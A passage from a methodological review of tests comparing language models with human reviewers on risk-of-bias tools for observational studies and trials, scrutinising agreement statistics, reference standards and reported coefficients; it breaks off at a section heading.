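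Lo and colleagues had expected the opposite, because in randomised trials reviewers tend to mark studies down for poor reporting. They suggest that the Newcastle-Ottawa Scale leaves reviewers to use their own judgement when a paper doesn't report something. The researchers also knew things that their papers left out, such as how unusual their patients were. But they were new to the scale, and some of the disagreement came from wording. Reviewers credited 59 of the 65 studies with "secure records" of exposure, while 44 of the researchers said they had used medical records, which earned no star in the survey. The data also include an example of the kappa paradox, in which reviewers and researchers gave the same answer for 82% of studies on whether the unexposed group came from the same population as the exposed group, but kappa was exactly 0.

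Like the reviewers, a language model that works from the published paper can't find out what the researchers know. If the researchers' own answers were right, a model that matched the reviewers in that study would have overrated many of the studies.

### Do the ratings track bias?

Agreement would matter less if correctness could be checked directly, and Hartling and colleagues attempted such a check. They reasoned that if low-scoring studies are more biased, their results should differ systematically from those of high-scoring studies on the same question. Within each of the eight meta-analyses, they divided the pooled odds ratio of the studies that met an item on the scale by that of the studies that didn't. A ratio of 1 means no difference. For example, if the studies with a comparability star had a pooled odds ratio of 0.80 and those without had 0.60, the ratio would be 1.33. The team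 then combined the eight ratios for each item, and did the same for the total score.

They found no association for any item or for the total. A parallel analysis of 154 randomised trials, rated with the tool that preceded RoB 2, found no significant differences either.

This is weak evidence that the ratings are worthless, but it doesn't support the view that they work. The samples may have been too small to detect a difference. Bias can also push results in either direction, so that exaggerated and understated effects cancel out when pooled. Ratings that reviewers can't agree on are also noisy, which would obscure a real relationship. And the Newcastle-Ottawa Scale's stars can fail to reflect a study's most important flaw, as they did with velotrine, in which case they shouldn't be expected to track that flaw's effects.

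### What a model can fairly be asked to match

Human reviewers do not agree closely with each other. Without tailored training, their agreement ranged from chance level to about 63% on ROBINS-I, and from a kappa near 0 to an ICC above 0.60 on the Newcastle-Ottawa Scale. In *The revised Cochrane risk of bias tool for randomized trials (RoB 2)*, Minozzi, Cinquini and colleagues (2020) also found low agreement on randomized trials. It would be unreasonable to require a model to match one human team 90% of the time when a second human team would not do so.

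The figures from Saadi and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how often a model that made no mistakes would agree with a review. The estimate assumes that every review is equally likely to choose the correct one of four ratings, that reviews make errors independently, and that errors are spread evenly over the three wrong ratings. Agreement of 63% between two reviews then implies that each is correct about 78% of the time. The model would therefore agree with a given review on only about 78% of studies, and the other 22% would be counted as its errors. However, reviews reading the same incomplete paper probably make some of the same mistakes. If so, they are correct less than 78% of the time, and the model would agree with them less often too.

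The fairest comparison is with a second, independent human team (team B) that rates the same studies as the first (team A) with the same version of the tool. If the model agrees with team A about as often as team B does, it is performing at the level of a human reviewer on that measure. The sample has to be the same because kappa depends on the mix of ratings, so a kappa of 0.40 on one set of papers can't serve as a pass mark for another. The comparison should also include a program that always gives the most common rating. A useful model has to beat that program on kappa and on its ability to pick out the sounder studies. Publishing the full table of counts would let readers calculate every measure and see whether the model's errors were mostly too lenient.

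A model that passed this test could still do more damage than the second team. Different teams make partly different mistakes, so a reader who compares their reviews may notice them. If fifty teams use the same model, and it tends to overlook confounders that a paper doesn't mention, all fifty reviews can contain the same mistake.

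## How do models compare with human reviewers on ROBINS-I?

Researchers at the Mayo Clinic have run the two main tests of language models on ROBINS-I. In 2024, GPT-4 looked about as good as a second human team on the overall rating but much worse on the separate domains. In 2026, three newer models usually gave the same ratings when rerun, but none matched the human reviewers' overall rating on more than 40% of studies.

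### GPT-4 in 2024

*Integrating large language models in systematic reviews* (Hasan, Saadi and colleagues, 2024) compared OpenAI's GPT-4 with human reviewers in rating non-randomised studies with ROBINS-I. GPT-4 and the humans gave the same overall rating to 61% of the studies. When Saadi and colleagues compared published reviews, two reviews of the same study agreed on the overall rating 63% of the time, so by this measure GPT-4 was nearly as good as a second review team.

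GPT-4 did worse on the domains. *Generative artificial intelligence use in evidence synthesis* (Clark, Barton and colleagues, 2025) reviews 19 tests of AI tools on the steps of a systematic review, including this one. It reports that GPT-4 rated 307 studies on all seven domains, and that 56% of the 2,149 ratings differed from those two human reviewers had settled on. GPT-4 therefore agreed with the humans on 44% of domain ratings, while the published reviews agreed with each other on an average of 61%. The samples differ, so the 17-point gap is only rough, but it is far larger than the 2-point gap on the overall rating.

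A model can do better on the overall rating than on the domains because the overall rating in ROBINS-I is the worst domain rating. Human reviewers rated the velotrine study at serious risk of bias because the researchers had not adjusted for kidney function. A model might overlook kidney function and rate confounding moderate, then rate missing data serious because 2% of the patients left the insurer. It would be wrong about both domains and still agree with the humans on the overall rating. Its ratings would mislead a reviewer who wanted to know which way the bias ran or whether a better analysis could remove it.

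Hasan's team also reported a Kendall coefficient of 0.35 for the overall rating, which means GPT-4's ordering of the studies from least to most biased only loosely followed the humans'. The coefficient compares order, so a model that always rated one step more severely than the humans could still score perfectly. Raw agreement was highest on the classification of interventions, but the Kendall coefficient was highest on selection of participants, missing data and measurement of outcomes, where Hasan and colleagues considered agreement moderate. The difference may arise because reviewers rate most studies alike on classification, which makes the usual rating easy to match but leaves little order to reproduce.

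The team concluded that a model still needs to work alongside an independent human reviewer, and proposed a framework for using models in reviews.

### Three newer models in 2026

In 2026 Wang, Murad and Rajjo reported a test on 171 non-randomised studies that two independent review teams had already rated with ROBINS-I. Saadi and colleagues had also found 171 such studies, and the two projects share researchers, so the human ratings almost certainly come from the same published reviews. Those reviews predate version 2 of ROBINS-I, so the test covers the 2016 version.

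Claude, Gemini and GPT each rated every study twice. The researchers set the models up as agents that followed the structure of the tool, which gave them more guidance than a chatbot asked for its opinion of a paper. *Large Language Model Risk of Bias Assessment for Studies in Environmental Health* (Adam, Agai and colleagues, 2026) cites what is almost certainly the same study, with Saadi as first author, and gives the versions as Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini-3 Fast and GPT-5.2 Instant. Judging by their names, the last two are built for speed, so the test doesn't compare the three companies' best models. It also doesn't cover newer models such as Claude Sonnet 5.5, which Adam and colleagues were using by July 2026 to help write their analysis code.

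Wang and colleagues first measured consistency, which they call reliability, and then agreement with the humans, which they call accuracy:

| | Claude | Gemini | GPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same rating on both runs, range across domains | 79.5–98.0% | 76.7–100% | 70.9–95.6% |
| AC1 between the two runs, range across domains | 0.729–0.975 | 0.680–1.0 | 0.596–0.944 |
| Same overall rating as the humans | Below 40% | 40.0% | 23.0% |

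Claude's ratings were highly consistent between runs but agreed poorly with the human reviewers' ratings. Its two runs matched on at least 79.5% of studies in every domain, while its agreement with the humans ranged from 14.4% to 68.5%. Picking one of the four ratings at random would match the humans about 25% of the time, so Claude did worse than chance in its worst domain. GPT did no better than chance on the overall rating, and it matched the humans on only 14.3% of studies for selection of participants. Gemini did best, with 79.6% agreement on deviations from intended interventions and 73.9% on measurement of outcomes.

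A model can easily give consistent ratings across runs and still disagree with human reviewers. Runs differ when chance in how the model generates text changes its answer, and chance has little effect if the model firmly applies a rule of its own. Suppose human reviewers rate selective reporting moderate whenever a study like velotrine has no public analysis plan, and a model always rates it serious. Two runs of the model will match on every such study, even though the model never agrees with the humans. The student raters in the study by Oremus and colleagues showed the same pattern.

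Rerunning a model is therefore a poor check on its ratings. It can expose ratings that are almost arbitrary, but a reviewer who got "serious" twice from Claude would have learned little about whether human reviewers would agree. Errors that follow a fixed pattern may be correctable. If a model is always one step too severe, a reviewer can move every rating down a step, but no such adjustment will work if it is severe about some papers and lenient about others for no visible reason. A full table of the model's ratings against the humans' could distinguish these cases, which agreement percentages can't do.

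The low overall scores may partly come from the worst-domain rule, which helped GPT-4 in the earlier test. Suppose human reviewers rate a batch of studies moderate overall, and a model wrongly rates each domain serious 10% of the time, independently of the others. About 90% of its domain ratings are right, but the chance that it makes no errors across a study's seven domains is only 0.9⁷, or 48%. It would rate the other 52% of the studies serious overall. If the human reviewers had rated a study serious, the same errors would not make the model's overall rating wrong.

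The two tests used different papers, human ratings and procedures, so the fall from 61% for GPT-4 to 23.0% for GPT-5.2 Instant doesn't show that OpenAI's models got worse at this task. The results seem to conflict on selection of participants, where GPT-4 had one of its best Kendall coefficients and GPT-5.2 Instant had very poor agreement. But one model could produce both results if it ranked the studies roughly as humans do while rating them more harshly or leniently.

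Wang and colleagues concluded that current off-the-shelf models cannot reliably assess risk of bias with ROBINS-I, but described Gemini as having high reliability and moderate-to-high accuracy. That description rests partly on chance-corrected figures that are inconsistent.

### Three coefficients that are too high

Gemini's agreement on the overall rating was 40.0%, with a reported AC1 of 0.672. Ordinary AC1 corrects the observed agreement downwards for chance, so it can never be higher than the observed agreement. With four ratings, this correction is also limited, so each agreement percentage allows only a narrow range of AC1 values. The table compares that range with the seven pairs of figures that the team reports for single domains and overall ratings.

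| Model and rating | Agreement with humans | Reported AC1 | Possible AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, deviations from intended interventions | 79.6% | 0.848 | 0.73 to 0.80 |
| Gemini, measurement of outcomes | 73.9% | 0.702 | 0.65 to 0.74 |
| Gemini, overall | 40.0% | 0.672 | 0.20 to 0.40 |
| GPT, measurement of outcomes | 62.8% | 0.571 | 0.50 to 0.63 |
| GPT, classification of interventions | 57.8% | 0.498 | 0.44 to 0.58 |
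| GPT, selection of participants | 14.3% | −0.041 | −0.14 to 0.14 |
| GPT, overall | 23.0% | 0.267 | −0.03 to 0.23 |

Three of the seven values, including both overall ratings, are impossible for ordinary AC1. The most likely explanation is that the researchers used a weighted version of the coefficient, usually called AC2, which gives partial credit for near misses. In the abstract they call the measure Gwet's AC1 and do not mention weights, so this explanation is unconfirmed.

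An invented example shows how much the weights could matter. Suppose Gemini and the humans each rated half of 100 studies moderate and half serious, gave the same rating to 40, and were one step apart on the other 60. With linear weights, a one-step miss on a four-point scale counts as two-thirds of a match, so the weighted agreement is 0.40 + 0.60 × 2/3 = 0.80. The weighted agreement expected by chance is 0.39, so the coefficient is (0.80 − 0.39) / (1 − 0.39) = 0.67, almost exactly the figure reported for Gemini. For the same ratings, the unweighted AC1 would be 0.28 and Cohen's kappa would be −0.20, which is worse than chance.

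Adam and colleagues report a real example of this from their test of a model on a different instrument. The model's ratings matched the humans' exactly 64.5% of the time, with a weighted AC2 of 0.882 and a weighted kappa of 0.199. They label the 0.882 figure as AC2, so readers can tell why it is higher than the exact agreement.

Weighting doesn't explain all the figures in the table. If the Mayo team had applied linear weights to all seven pairs, the four figures within the possible range would mean that the models' ratings were often two or more steps away from the humans'. The team may have weighted only some figures, calculated some percentages and coefficients on different sets of studies, or made an error. Until that is settled, the raw percentages are the safer guide. Gemini disagreed with the humans on the overall rating of six studies in ten, so its accuracy is hard to call moderate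 to high.

### Which studies counted

The Mayo team also limited its comparison to studies whose domain ratings the two human teams agreed on, and it scored agreement only where a model's two runs matched.

Keeping only agreed ratings should normally raise the models' scores. Two teams are more likely to agree on a clear-cut paper than on a borderline one, so the filter removes many of the hard cases. It also makes the reference standard more trustworthy. Each published review gives the right overall rating about 78% of the time, by the earlier rough estimate from Saadi and colleagues' figures. On the same assumptions, two reviews that agree are right about 97% of the time. A model that made no mistakes would therefore score about 97% on the filtered studies, and noise in the human ratings could not explain a score of 40% or 23%. The 97% is too high, though, if later review teams copied some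 of the earlier ratings.

The filter also means that the two human teams agree on 100% of the remaining studies by construction, so their agreement can't serve as a fair benchmark for the model. It may leave a more lopsided mix of ratings too. If both teams had rated nearly every remaining study low risk for deviations from intended interventions, for example, a program that always answered "low" could have matched or beaten Gemini's 79.6%.

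Scoring a model only where its two runs match also tends to help it, because when the runs differ, at least one of them must disagree with the humans. This helps an inconsistent model most. In each model's least consistent domain, the rule dropped 29.1% of the studies for GPT and 20.5% for Claude. A reviewer who runs a model once gets all of those ratings and can't tell which ones would have changed on a second run.

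On the studies that the two filters removed, a model's average agreement with a single human team is at most 50%. Where the two human teams differ, the model can match only one of them, and where the teams agree but the model's two runs differ, only one run can match. If 63% of the studies passed the first filter, as seems likely from the earlier figures, and at least 76.7% of those passed the second, Gemini's agreement with a single human team across all the studies was at most about 45%, and GPT's was at most about 38%. The two human teams agreed with each other on 63%.

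In the weakest domains, the filters may have lowered the scores a little, since the models could have scored above 14% on the excluded studies. But the filters could not have hidden a performance close to that of a second human team. The scores have wide margins of error. About 108 of the 171 studies would pass the first filter on the overall rating, and as few as 83 of those might pass the second for Gemini. With 83 studies, a result of 40.0% is compatible with a true figure of about 30% to 50%, which is well below 63%.

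### Tests on other versions of the tool

Little other evidence exists for this family of tools. Clark and colleagues searched five databases up to 17 January 2025 and found three eligible tests of models on risk of bias, and only the one by Hasan and colleagues used ROBINS-I. In November 2026 Adam and colleagues still found that few researchers had tested models on anything other than randomised trials, with inconsistent results. Neither team mentions a test on version 2 of ROBINS-I or on ROBINS-E, the related tool for exposures.

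The results on the 2016 form may not carry over to version 2. Version 2 uses flow charts to propose ratings, so a model that rates more harshly than human reviewers might agree with them more often. It might also agree less often, because a small disagreement about how substantial the uncontrolled confounding is can change an answer and therefore the rating. To find out, researchers would need studies that people have rated on the new form, since reviewers rated the 171 studies on the old one.

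## How do models compare on the Newcastle-Ottawa Scale and other checklists for observational studies?

Language models agree with human reviewers much more often on the Newcastle-Ottawa Scale than on ROBINS-I. They match reviewers on about four in five Newcastle-Ottawa items, whereas none of the three models that Wang and colleagues tested on ROBINS-I matched the humans' overall rating on more than 40% of studies. Part of the gap comes from how the tools are scored. Most Newcastle-Ottawa items have only two outcomes, star or no star, and many cohorts earn most of the stars, so a model can often agree with people without being able to tell good studies from bad ones. Researchers also tend to emphasize agreement on single items, which can be much higher than agreement on the total score.

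### Thirty cohorts and three models

Xia, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing risk of bias of cohort studies with large language models*, randomly selected 30 cohort studies included in Cochrane reviews, on subjects from COVID-19 to appendicitis. They uploaded each paper as a PDF to ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Moonshot AI's Moonshot-v1-128k. Each model rated each study twice, using a prompt with detailed criteria for every item.

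The team used a modified Newcastle-Ottawa Scale without stars. It asks eight questions, such as whether the groups received similar treatments apart from the one under study, and each is answered definitely yes, probably yes, probably no or definitely no. The team counted both "yes" answers as low risk and both "no" answers as high risk. When a paper lacked the information, the model still had to choose one of the "probably" answers.

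ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 each gave the same rating as a panel of three experts 83% of the time, and Moonshot did so 81% of the time. The models did worst on judging whether the groups' other treatments were similar, at 67% to 70%, which Xia and colleagues attributed to vague reporting in the papers. On adjustment for confounders, scores ranged from 77% for Moonshot to 92% for ChatGPT-4o.

These percentages hide a large difference between the models. One item concerns how well the researchers assessed prognostic factors, the characteristics that help predict the outcome. For this item, the published sensitivity, specificity (the share of low-risk ratings that the model also called low) and F1 scores (which combine sensitivity with the share of a model's high-risk flags that were right) are enough to recover the counts over the two runs:

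| Prognostic factors | ChatGPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Moonshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts said high risk, and the model agreed | 9 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Experts said low risk, but the model said high | 0 of 40 | 2 of 40 | 10 of 40 |
| Ratings that matched the experts' | 82% | 80% | 80% |

All three models score about equally well on the bottom row, but ChatGPT-4o and Moonshot made different errors. ChatGPT-4o missed more than half of the high-risk ratings, and all of its errors were lenient, while Moonshot missed two and made ten false alarms. A program that always answered "low risk" would score 67% on this item. Moonshot also detected more of the high-risk ratings on population selection, with a sensitivity of 0.92, compared with 0.55 for ChatGPT-4o and 0.54 for DeepSeek-V3. A reviewer who used ChatGPT-4o to decide which cohorts needed a closer look at how people were selected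 would have missed nearly half of those that the experts thought were flawed.

DeepSeek-V3 also had a precision of zero on the "confidence in the outcome" item, meaning none of its high-risk flags were correct.

### The experts saw the models' answers

The experts' final ratings were not independent of the models, because the experts saw the models' ratings before agreeing on their own. After a preliminary assessment, they compared the models' ratings with those in the Cochrane reviews and went back to the papers where the two conflicted.

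Having experts recheck their disagreements with the models may have improved the reference standard, since a model can notice something that three people missed. It probably also raised the models' scores, because experts could switch to a model's answer after seeing it, while ratings on which the model and the humans made the same mistake were not rechecked. For example, if the models had matched the experts' first ratings on 180 of 240 items (75%) and the experts then switched to the models' answers on 20 of the other 60, the score would rise to 83% with no change in the models' answers.

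The paper doesn't report how many ratings changed, so the real effect could be smaller or larger than this. Xia and colleagues also acknowledge that they have no figures on how well the three experts agreed, so the 83% can't be compared with the performance of a second human team.

The team reports that ChatGPT-4o took 33 seconds per paper, 97.3% faster than the 20 minutes a person needs. This estimate also calls for caution, because the 20 minutes comes from earlier research on randomised trials and includes data extraction as well as judging bias. The 33 seconds also excludes any time a person spends checking the output.

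### Two tests of commercial tools

In November 2026, two companies presented tests of commercial tools at the European conference of ISPOR, a professional society for health economics and outcomes research. Dubey, Prajapati and colleagues, in *CAN AI MATCH THE HUMAN EYE?*, tested MetaSLR, a platform powered by Claude Sonnet 4.6. They all work for Pharmacoevidence, the company behind MetaSLR, so they had an interest in a good result. The tool and a human expert who could not see its answers each filled in the standard eight-item form for 31 studies of lung disease.

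The tool and the expert agreed on 200 of 248 items (81%), but the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) for total scores was only 0.41.

The two results are compatible because small disagreements on individual items add up in the total score. The 48 disagreements average about 1.5 per study. If they fell at random, the tool and the expert would have a 19% chance (0.81⁸) of agreeing on all eight items of a study. Some disagreements cancel out within a study, for example when the tool gives a star for follow-up that the expert doesn't, and the expert gives one for exposure records that the tool doesn't. The rest change the total by at least one star.

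How much this matters depends on how different the studies are to begin with:

ICC = V / (V + E)

V is the variance of the studies' true totals, and E is the variance of each rater's errors. Suppose each disagreement shifts the total by one star, up or down at random. The difference between the tool's total and the expert's then has a variance of about 1.55. Half of that comes from each rater, so E is about 0.77. For the ICC to be 0.41, V must be about 0.54, which means the true totals have a standard deviation of only 0.7 stars. The 31 studies probably deserved similar scores, so an error of one star was enough to change their ranking. If the true totals had a standard deviation of two stars, the same 48 disagreements would give an ICC of 0.84.

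Dubey and colleagues describe the tool's agreement with the expert as unbiased because their average totals differed by only 0.06 stars, or about two stars over all 31 studies. The average can hide errors on individual studies, since an extra star for one offsets a missing star on another, and a review team uses the total to decide how far to trust each study. Human reviewers also disagree on totals. Their kappa was 0.29 in the test by Hartling and colleagues, while the tool's weighted kappa was 0.40. However, the samples and the kind of kappa differ, and Dubey and colleagues had no second person rate all 31 studies.

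The tool agreed least with the expert on whether follow-up was long enough (61%). Hartling's reviewers agreed best on that item because they had a minimum length to check against. The form leaves a blank for the review team's own minimum. If nobody gave the tool a number, it and the expert each had to choose one, and the 61% would mostly measure whether they chose the same number. The sample also included conference abstracts, which in some cases gave the tool too little information.

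Pierre and Reinhart, in *AUTOMATING QUALITY ASSESSMENT*, tested an appraisal function sold by Nested Knowledge. They work for a different company, Tantalus Medical, which carries out reviews and stands to gain if appraisal becomes cheaper. They began with 170 cohort studies from three reviews, all rated or checked by the same person, but only 24 of the papers had a licence that allowed them to be given to an AI system.

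Across studies, the tool's median precision and accuracy were both 0.75, and its median recall was 1.00. Pierre and Reinhart attribute the high recall to the tool's ability to answer the questions for nearly all the studies. Recall here therefore measures whether the tool gave an answer, not its sensitivity in detecting flawed studies. The median F1 score of 0.86 adds no information because it can be calculated from a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 1.00.

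Pierre and Reinhart report that the tool's errors were mostly false positives, but "positive" could mean two things. If it means a star, the tool gave stars that the human had withheld, so its errors were lenient. If it means any answer, a false positive is just a wrong answer, and the errors could have been lenient or strict. Their explanation of recall fits the second reading better. Under either reading, the tool matched the human on about six of the eight items in a typical study.

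### PFAS studies and the Navigation Guide

Adam and colleagues ran the largest of these tests, using 128 observational studies of human health and PFAS, a family of long-lasting industrial chemicals. The studies came from a review behind the US National Academies' 2022 guidance for doctors on PFAS exposure. Two experienced reviewers rated each study on eight domains of the Navigation Guide, copied out the passages they relied on, and reached a consensus rating.

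The researchers then gave GPT-5-mini the copied passages and the PFAS-specific instructions the reviewers had used, but not the papers or the reviewers' reasons. They repeated the test with Gemini 3 to see whether the results depended on the model. Because the models were given the passages, the test measured how well they judged the evidence, not whether they could find it.

Adam and colleagues counted exact matches and near matches, in which the two ratings are on the same side of the scale, such as "low" and "probably low". The last row of the table, calculated from the published counts, shows how a program that always answered "low" would have scored.

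| Comparison | Exact match | Near match | Weighted kappa (exact) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini and the consensus | 64.5% | 91.9% | 0.20 |
| Gemini 3 and the consensus | 50.7% | 95.6% | 0.16 |
| The two reviewers with each other | 81.2% | 97.5% | 0.14 |
| Always "low" and the consensus | 91.8% | 97.5% | 0 |

Adam and colleagues compare the models' scores with a human rate of 88% to 91% for exact matches. That rate measures how often each reviewer matched the consensus the two reached together, so each had helped to write the answers. A fairer comparison is how often the two reviewers gave exactly the same rating before they conferred, which was 81% of the time. The models' scores are still well below that.

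The sample has so few studies that anyone thought were biased that each measure of agreement ranks the raters differently. The consensus was "low" for 924 of the 1,007 ratings, "probably low" for 58, "probably high" for 25 and "high" for none. A program that always answered "low" would have matched the consensus exactly more often than either model did, and slightly more often than either reviewer did. Counting near matches, it would have agreed with the consensus as often as the two reviewers agreed with each other. By kappa, however, the models agreed with the consensus at least as well as the two reviewers agreed with each other, though the margins of error overlap.

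The 25 cases that reviewers rated "probably high" are the only direct evidence on whether the model could detect a high risk of bias. GPT-5-mini rated 15 of them on the high side of the scale and 10 on the low side. It also rated roughly 75 other cases on the high side, so about one in six of its high-side ratings matched the reviewers'.

Adam and colleagues conclude that the models tended to be stricter than people. GPT-5-mini was stricter than the consensus on 33% of ratings and more lenient on 3%, but this partly reflects the sample. No rating can be more lenient than "low", so only 83 ratings left room for a lenient error. GPT-5-mini made one on 29 of these (35%), which is close to its rate of strict errors. In the test by Xia and colleagues, ChatGPT-4o's errors on prognostic factors were all lenient, so it would be unsafe to assume that models err on the side of caution.

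### When the model and the reviewers clashed

A PFAS specialist on Adam's team re-examined the 85 ratings on which GPT-5-mini and the reviewers' consensus fell on opposite sides of the scale. After reading the reasons for both ratings, the specialist agreed with the reviewers on 40 and with the model on 26, and chose something in between on the other 19. On selection bias, which had the most of these disagreements, the specialist kept the reviewers' rating in only 11 of 31 cases. On confounding, the specialist's rating was on the model's side of the scale in 9 of 14 cases.

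This is the best evidence so far that a model can be useful for checking reviewers' ratings. It also shows how much a reference standard can change when an expert reads a model's arguments, as may have happened in the test by Xia and colleagues. The specialist was not blinded and re-examined only the ratings on which the model and the reviewers disagreed, so errors they shared stayed in the consensus.

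In the abstract they submitted in April 2026, Adam and colleagues concluded that models might be accurate enough to serve as a second reviewer with human oversight. In the final paper, published in November, they wrote more cautiously that models can flag cases for people to check but are not ready to be an independent second reviewer.

They also ran each rating five times. GPT-5-mini gave the same answer every time for 62% of ratings and Gemini 3 for 59%. GPT-5-mini did so for only 32% of selection bias ratings. Xia and colleagues had found the same answer on both runs at least 93% of the time, but two runs are more likely to match than five, and their merged scale had only two levels. Taking the most common of the five answers did not improve GPT-5-mini's exact agreement, which stayed at 64%.

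In a further test, the models had to find the relevant passages in the full papers themselves. GPT-5-mini's exact agreement rose from 64.5% to 74.4%, but its weighted kappa stayed at 0.20 and its kappa for near matches fell from 0.24 to 0.08. Answering "low" more often would produce this pattern, because in this sample it raises agreement whether or not the model has understood the study. The model may have searched selectively for passages that described sound methods. The higher agreement therefore doesn't show that models do better without human help.

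GPT-5-mini cost about 25 cents per paper and Gemini 3 about one cent, so the price will not stop anyone from using them.

### The same studies in a kinder light

Six months before the final paper, two members of the team, Agai and Robinson, presented a conference abstract on the same 128 studies. *AI-ASSISTED RISK OF BIAS ASSESSMENT IN OBSERVATIONAL STUDIES* reported agreement of 95% to 100% in domains that depend on explicit reporting and 76% to 89% in domains that need more judgement. They concluded that the model's reasoning and assessments were similar to a human assessor's. Agai is the founder and chief executive of PICO Portal, which makes software for systematic reviews.

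The abstract does not state which kind of agreement these ranges describe, but they look like near matches. In the final paper, near matches for GPT-5-mini ran from 76% to 99% across the domains, while exact matches ran from 28% to 91%. Selection bias was the worst domain by either measure, and how well the model appears to agree with people there depends heavily on which measure is reported.

Merging "low" and "probably low" puts 98% of this sample in one class, so near agreement above 90% is almost guaranteed for any model that mostly gives favourable ratings. Such agreement doesn't show that the model judges as a person does. Counting near matches is still defensible because, as Adam and colleagues point out, moving a study from "low" to "probably low" would seldom change a review's conclusions.

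### Missing information is not the same as bias

The reasons that GPT-5-mini gave for its stricter ratings have a common thread. On selective reporting, it gave a slightly worse rating than the reviewers on 54 studies, and on 52 of them its reason was that the paper mentioned no protocol written in advance. On exposure measurement, it marked papers down for not describing the laboratory's quality control. On average across the domains, 40% of the conflicts arose because the model treated missing information as a sign of bias, while the reviewers tended to assume that the work had been done properly. (A model's stated reason need not be what produced its rating, as Adam and colleagues note.)

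It isn't clear who is right. A laboratory that measures blood samples for many studies probably does check its instruments, and an expert in the field knows that. But Lo and colleagues found that reviewers usually gave cohort studies more stars than the researchers who ran those studies did, which suggests that generous assumptions like this one can be wrong.

The distinction also explains why models do well on reporting checklists. STROBE lists 22 items that a paper on an observational study should include. In *Agreement between large language models, human reviewers, and authors in evaluating STROBE*, Bilgin, Öztürk and colleagues (2026) had two models, five human reviewers and the papers' own authors apply it to 17 rheumatology papers. Overall agreement was 85%. The researchers told the models to judge only whether a paper reported each item, not how good its methods were. Models and people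 agreed perfectly on whether a paper had an informative abstract and stated its objectives, but agreed less on whether it described how it handled patients who dropped out.

A high STROBE score is therefore not evidence of low risk of bias. The velotrine paper could satisfy the checklist by listing its adjustment variables and reporting that it had no kidney tests, but its result would be just as confounded. *The Navigation Guide Systematic Review Methodology* likewise limits risk of bias to features that can push a result up or down, and excludes other standards of conduct and reporting. A model good at finding statements in a paper will look better on a checklist whose items depend on those statements. The Newcastle-Ottawa Scale has several such items, including whether exposure came from secure records.

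### Checklists that reviewers already automate

The Joanna Briggs Institute (JBI), an Australian research centre, publishes a separate checklist for each type of study, and reviewers often use the ones for cross-sectional and prevalence studies. Direct tests of models on those checklists are hard to find. Landerholm tested five models, the newest being Claude 3.5, on the JBI checklist for qualitative research and two similar tools, and described an "affirmation bias", a tendency to answer "yes" too often. This makes ratings too lenient on a checklist where "yes" means the study did something properly. The test covered only three papers, all qualitative, so it suggests a risk with yes-or-no checklists but can't show how large the bias would be for observational studies.

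*Risk of Bias Assessment of Diagnostic Accuracy Studies Using QUADAS 2* (2025) evaluates four models on ten studies of medical tests. QUADAS-2 has no domain for confounding because it assesses how well a test detects a disease, not whether an exposure causes one. The results therefore don't show how well models judge confounding.

Review teams are already using models to complete these checklists. The systematic review *Patient safety incidents in the psychiatric inpatient setting* used GPT-5 mini to complete the JBI checklists, including those for prevalence and cross-sectional studies. A person also rated 15% of the studies, and a second person looked into the differences. The team then converted each study's answers into a percentage and rated studies at 70% or below as low quality and those above 90% as excellent. The checklist score is a sum, like the Newcastle-Ottawa total, so a few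 wrong answers can move a study from one category to the next.

Checking 15% of studies can reveal a model that is wrong most of the time, but is less reliable for catching occasional errors. In a review of 100 studies, if the model made a serious mistake on one study in ten, a check of 15 would have about a 20% chance of missing every mistake. Finding one or two would do little to identify which of the other 85 studies were affected.

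*Impact of nutritional factors on the pharmacokinetics of ADHD medication* used a more careful method. One person and Gemini 3.1 Pro separately rated every study, using the Newcastle-Ottawa Scale for the observational ones, and the person re-examined the paper wherever the two differed. The model therefore served as the second reviewer, a role for which Adam and colleagues judged that models are not ready. Rechecking disagreements catches the model's errors when the person has rated correctly, and some of the person's errors, but it can't catch a flaw that both missed.

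## What do the larger studies of randomised trials show, and does it carry over?

Researchers have tested language models on randomised trials far more often than on observational studies, so those tests give the best evidence of how scores change with the model, the prompt and the human ratings used as the reference standard. On RoB 2, general-purpose models have usually matched human reviewers' overall rating for 35% to 65% of trials. The best models agree with human reviewers almost as well as two human teams agree with each other, but human teams often agree poorly on RoB 2, so this is a low standard.

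Some tests use RoB 2 and others use its 2011 predecessor, the original Cochrane tool, which many reviewers still prefer. The original tool has seven domains, including how researchers generated the random sequence, whether the staff enrolling patients could foresee the next allocation (allocation concealment), and who knew which treatment each patient was getting (blinding). Reviewers rate each domain as low, unclear or high risk of bias. The tool has no overall rating, so researchers who want one usually take the worst domain rating.

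### Two early tests with opposite results

Two tests from 2023 and 2024 seem to contradict each other. Pitre and colleagues had GPT-4 apply RoB 2 to 157 trials from 34 Cochrane reviews. Across three prompts, kappa for the overall rating was only 0.11 to 0.17. Lai, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Risk of Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials*, had ChatGPT and Claude rate 30 trials with a modified version of the original RoB tool. The two models matched human experts on 84.5% and 89.5% of items.

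The tools explain part of the difference. The modified tool has ten narrow items, such as whether the people assessing outcomes were blinded. It has no "unclear" option, and Lai and colleagues merged its four answers into low and high risk, so a random guess would be right half the time. It also has no overall rating, where small errors on individual items would add up. Each model rated each trial twice, and only 14 of ChatGPT's 60 assessments and 24 of Claude's 60 were right on all ten items.

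The reference standards differed too. In the test by Lai and colleagues, three senior experts set the rating criteria and later produced the reference standard. The team wrote the criteria into the prompt and refined it on pilot trials until the output matched the experts' ratings. GPT-4's ratings were compared with those of 34 separate review teams, whose working rules it had not been given.

High agreement also hid a weakness in the more successful test. The experts rated 12 of the 60 assessments as high risk for missing outcome data. ChatGPT flagged two of these and Claude five. ChatGPT matched the experts 78% of the time on this item, but a program that always answered "low risk" would have scored 80%.

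Eisele-Metzger, Lieberum and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the potential of Claude 2 for risk of bias assessment*, noted that Lai and colleagues had used an easier tool, a small sample and two-way scoring, but still found the results surprising. Their own results were much closer to those of Pitre and colleagues.

### The later tests

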